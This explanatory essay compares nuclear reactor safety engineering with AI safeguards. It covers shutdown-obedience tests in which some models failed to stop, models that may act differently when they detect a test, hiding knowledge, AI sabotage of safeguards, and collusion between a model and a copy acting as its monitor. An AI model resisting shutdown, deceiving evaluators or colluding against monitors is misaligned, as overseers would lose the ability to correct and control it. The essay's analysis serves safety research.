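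EBR-II's engineers could measure the feedbacks in small tests and use them to predict a full accident. No equation predicts an AI model's failure rate in one setting from its rate in another, so a single figure for its obedience is less useful. In Biyani and colleagues' results, Qwen failed to stop in 0.9 percent of tests based on software repairs and 11.7 percent of those based on command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, its failure rate was 6.1 percent overall but 18.2 percent when the instruction was a plain request to stop.

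A multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started with, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to remove questions that models could answer without knowing any biology.

AI developers do have the advantage of being able to run many more tests than reactor engineers, who managed only 19 loss-of-flow tests without a scram. Four of the seven models obeyed in all 3,000 tests based on developer sessions. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1 percent, or 1,000 per million. Showing that it was below 22 per million would take about 136,000 tests without a failure, only about twice as many as Biyani and colleagues ran in total.

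However, their 3,000 tests per model reused 50 sessions, so they were not independent. More importantly, a low failure rate on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. In the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reader suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99 percent success rate on one kind of task. The physicist who wrote the essay replied that a car can work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. EBR-II's engineers could work up to full power in steps because they had a theory they could use to predict what would happen at the next step. Without such a theory, success with a weaker AI system is little evidence that a more capable one will also succeed.

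The reader's suggestion still seems right for limits with a narrow purpose. It is easier to test whether an AI lacks specific biological knowledge than whether it is willing to accept shutdown in general.

### A core cannot recognize a test

EBR-II's fuel would expand the same way in a planned test as in a real accident, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A perfect test record would then prove little about how the model behaves in real use.

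Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each record was to have come from an evaluation. Records of software repairs and command-line tasks, with the shutdown instruction included, scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use. Tests built from real work can therefore look about as natural to these judges as real work.

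But the same developer sessions scored only 0.43 before the shutdown instruction appeared. The instruction made them look much more like tests, and any realistic shutdown instruction might do the same, because operators rarely send one. The scores also come from outside judges, so they don't show whether the tested models detected a test.

This problem affects a ceiling less. A model could pretend not to know something, but retraining it on the subject rewards correct answers and should soon reveal hidden knowledge. The filtered models' resistance to retraining is therefore better evidence of real ignorance than low scores alone. A test of a chip's computing quota also would not depend on what the software knew.

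### Faulty parts and hostile ones

Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling AI systems that may be trying to defeat those methods, considers several comparisons in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*. He objects to safety engineering as a model because it mostly deals with unexpected interactions between parts, while he is largely worried about AI systems that work against their safeguards. He does not base this objection on reactor physics. He thinks the way companies protect themselves from dishonest employees is a closer match.

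A company can have a randomly chosen colleague review each important change. If 1 in 100 employees is a spy, both the writer and the reviewer will be spies in about 1 in 10,000 cases. But if one AI model writes the change and a copy reviews it, they are likely to have the same motives, so the review may add almost nothing. Reactor engineers would call this a common-cause failure, and it would weaken any stop mechanism that uses one copy of a model to watch another.

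Shlegeris also thinks AI systems are in some ways easier to control than employees. A developer can watch everything the systems do, retrain them, and stage realistic opportunities for misconduct to see how they respond. The developer can also have a weaker but more trusted model check their actions. These advantages mostly strengthen monitoring added to a system, although staged opportunities could also test a built-in limit.

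Nuclear plants do prepare for hostile people. The NRC sends mock attackers to try to reach a plant's safety equipment while its guards defend it. These exercises test the fences, guards and plans meant to stop a saboteur, which temperature feedback isn't expected to do. An AI system that might sabotage its own safeguards needs protection designed to resist sabotage, which is a strong reason to keep a way of stopping it outside its reach.

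### Who pays for the limits?

A company may drop a safeguard that slows it down while its rivals advance. PYMNTS drew this contrast in an August headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while investors were unhappy with its growth. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen 18 percent to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

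Built-in limits don't always require more resources than separate monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter added less than 1 percent to the computing, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. The pattern is reversed in reactors, where HTR-PM's large, low-power cores helped make its electricity more expensive.

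Other limits have larger drawbacks. Cullen and colleagues' language model took much longer to reach its best performance when they also trained it to be neutral. A filter makes a model less useful to legitimate biologists, and it doesn't stop a rival from publishing an unfiltered one. Competition therefore threatens both built-in limits and separate stops, and neither solves this problem without rules that apply to every developer.

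Anyone who downloads a published model can leave out any monitor or switch that its developer used, so only the limits inside the model come with it. In this case, built-in limits do replace a separate way to stop the model, but only because no dependable one is available.

### Making the case for several safeguards

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has done enough before it resumes training. Liu reports that some readers asked what evidence they would ever see that OpenAI's models had met its requirements. Others suspected that a safety pause could be an excuse for disappointing results.

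Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases to address this problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it similarly and discusses how to adapt it to advanced AI. Shlegeris doubts the comparison, but thinks safety engineering probably has the most methodical way of arguing that a system is unlikely to fail.

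OpenAI's August post describes three kinds of protection that a safety case for training could cover. Alignment training makes harmful actions less likely, security measures restrict what a model can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so staff can respond. The post does not estimate how often each protection would fail or how often they would fail together.

The chance that all three protections fail together may be the hardest part to estimate. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If the defending models share training methods with the models they watch, one flaw could weaken all three. A convincing safety case would need to show that at least one way of stopping the system does not depend on a similar model behaving well.

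The safety argument also has to cover the risks of the particular system. Tests showing that a model lacks certain knowledge could support a safety claim about one type of weapon if the model only answers questions, but they would leave most of the risk uncovered for an agent that can run code and reach the internet. The agent's developer would still need a monitor that detects other kinds of trouble and a cutoff that works without the agent's cooperation.
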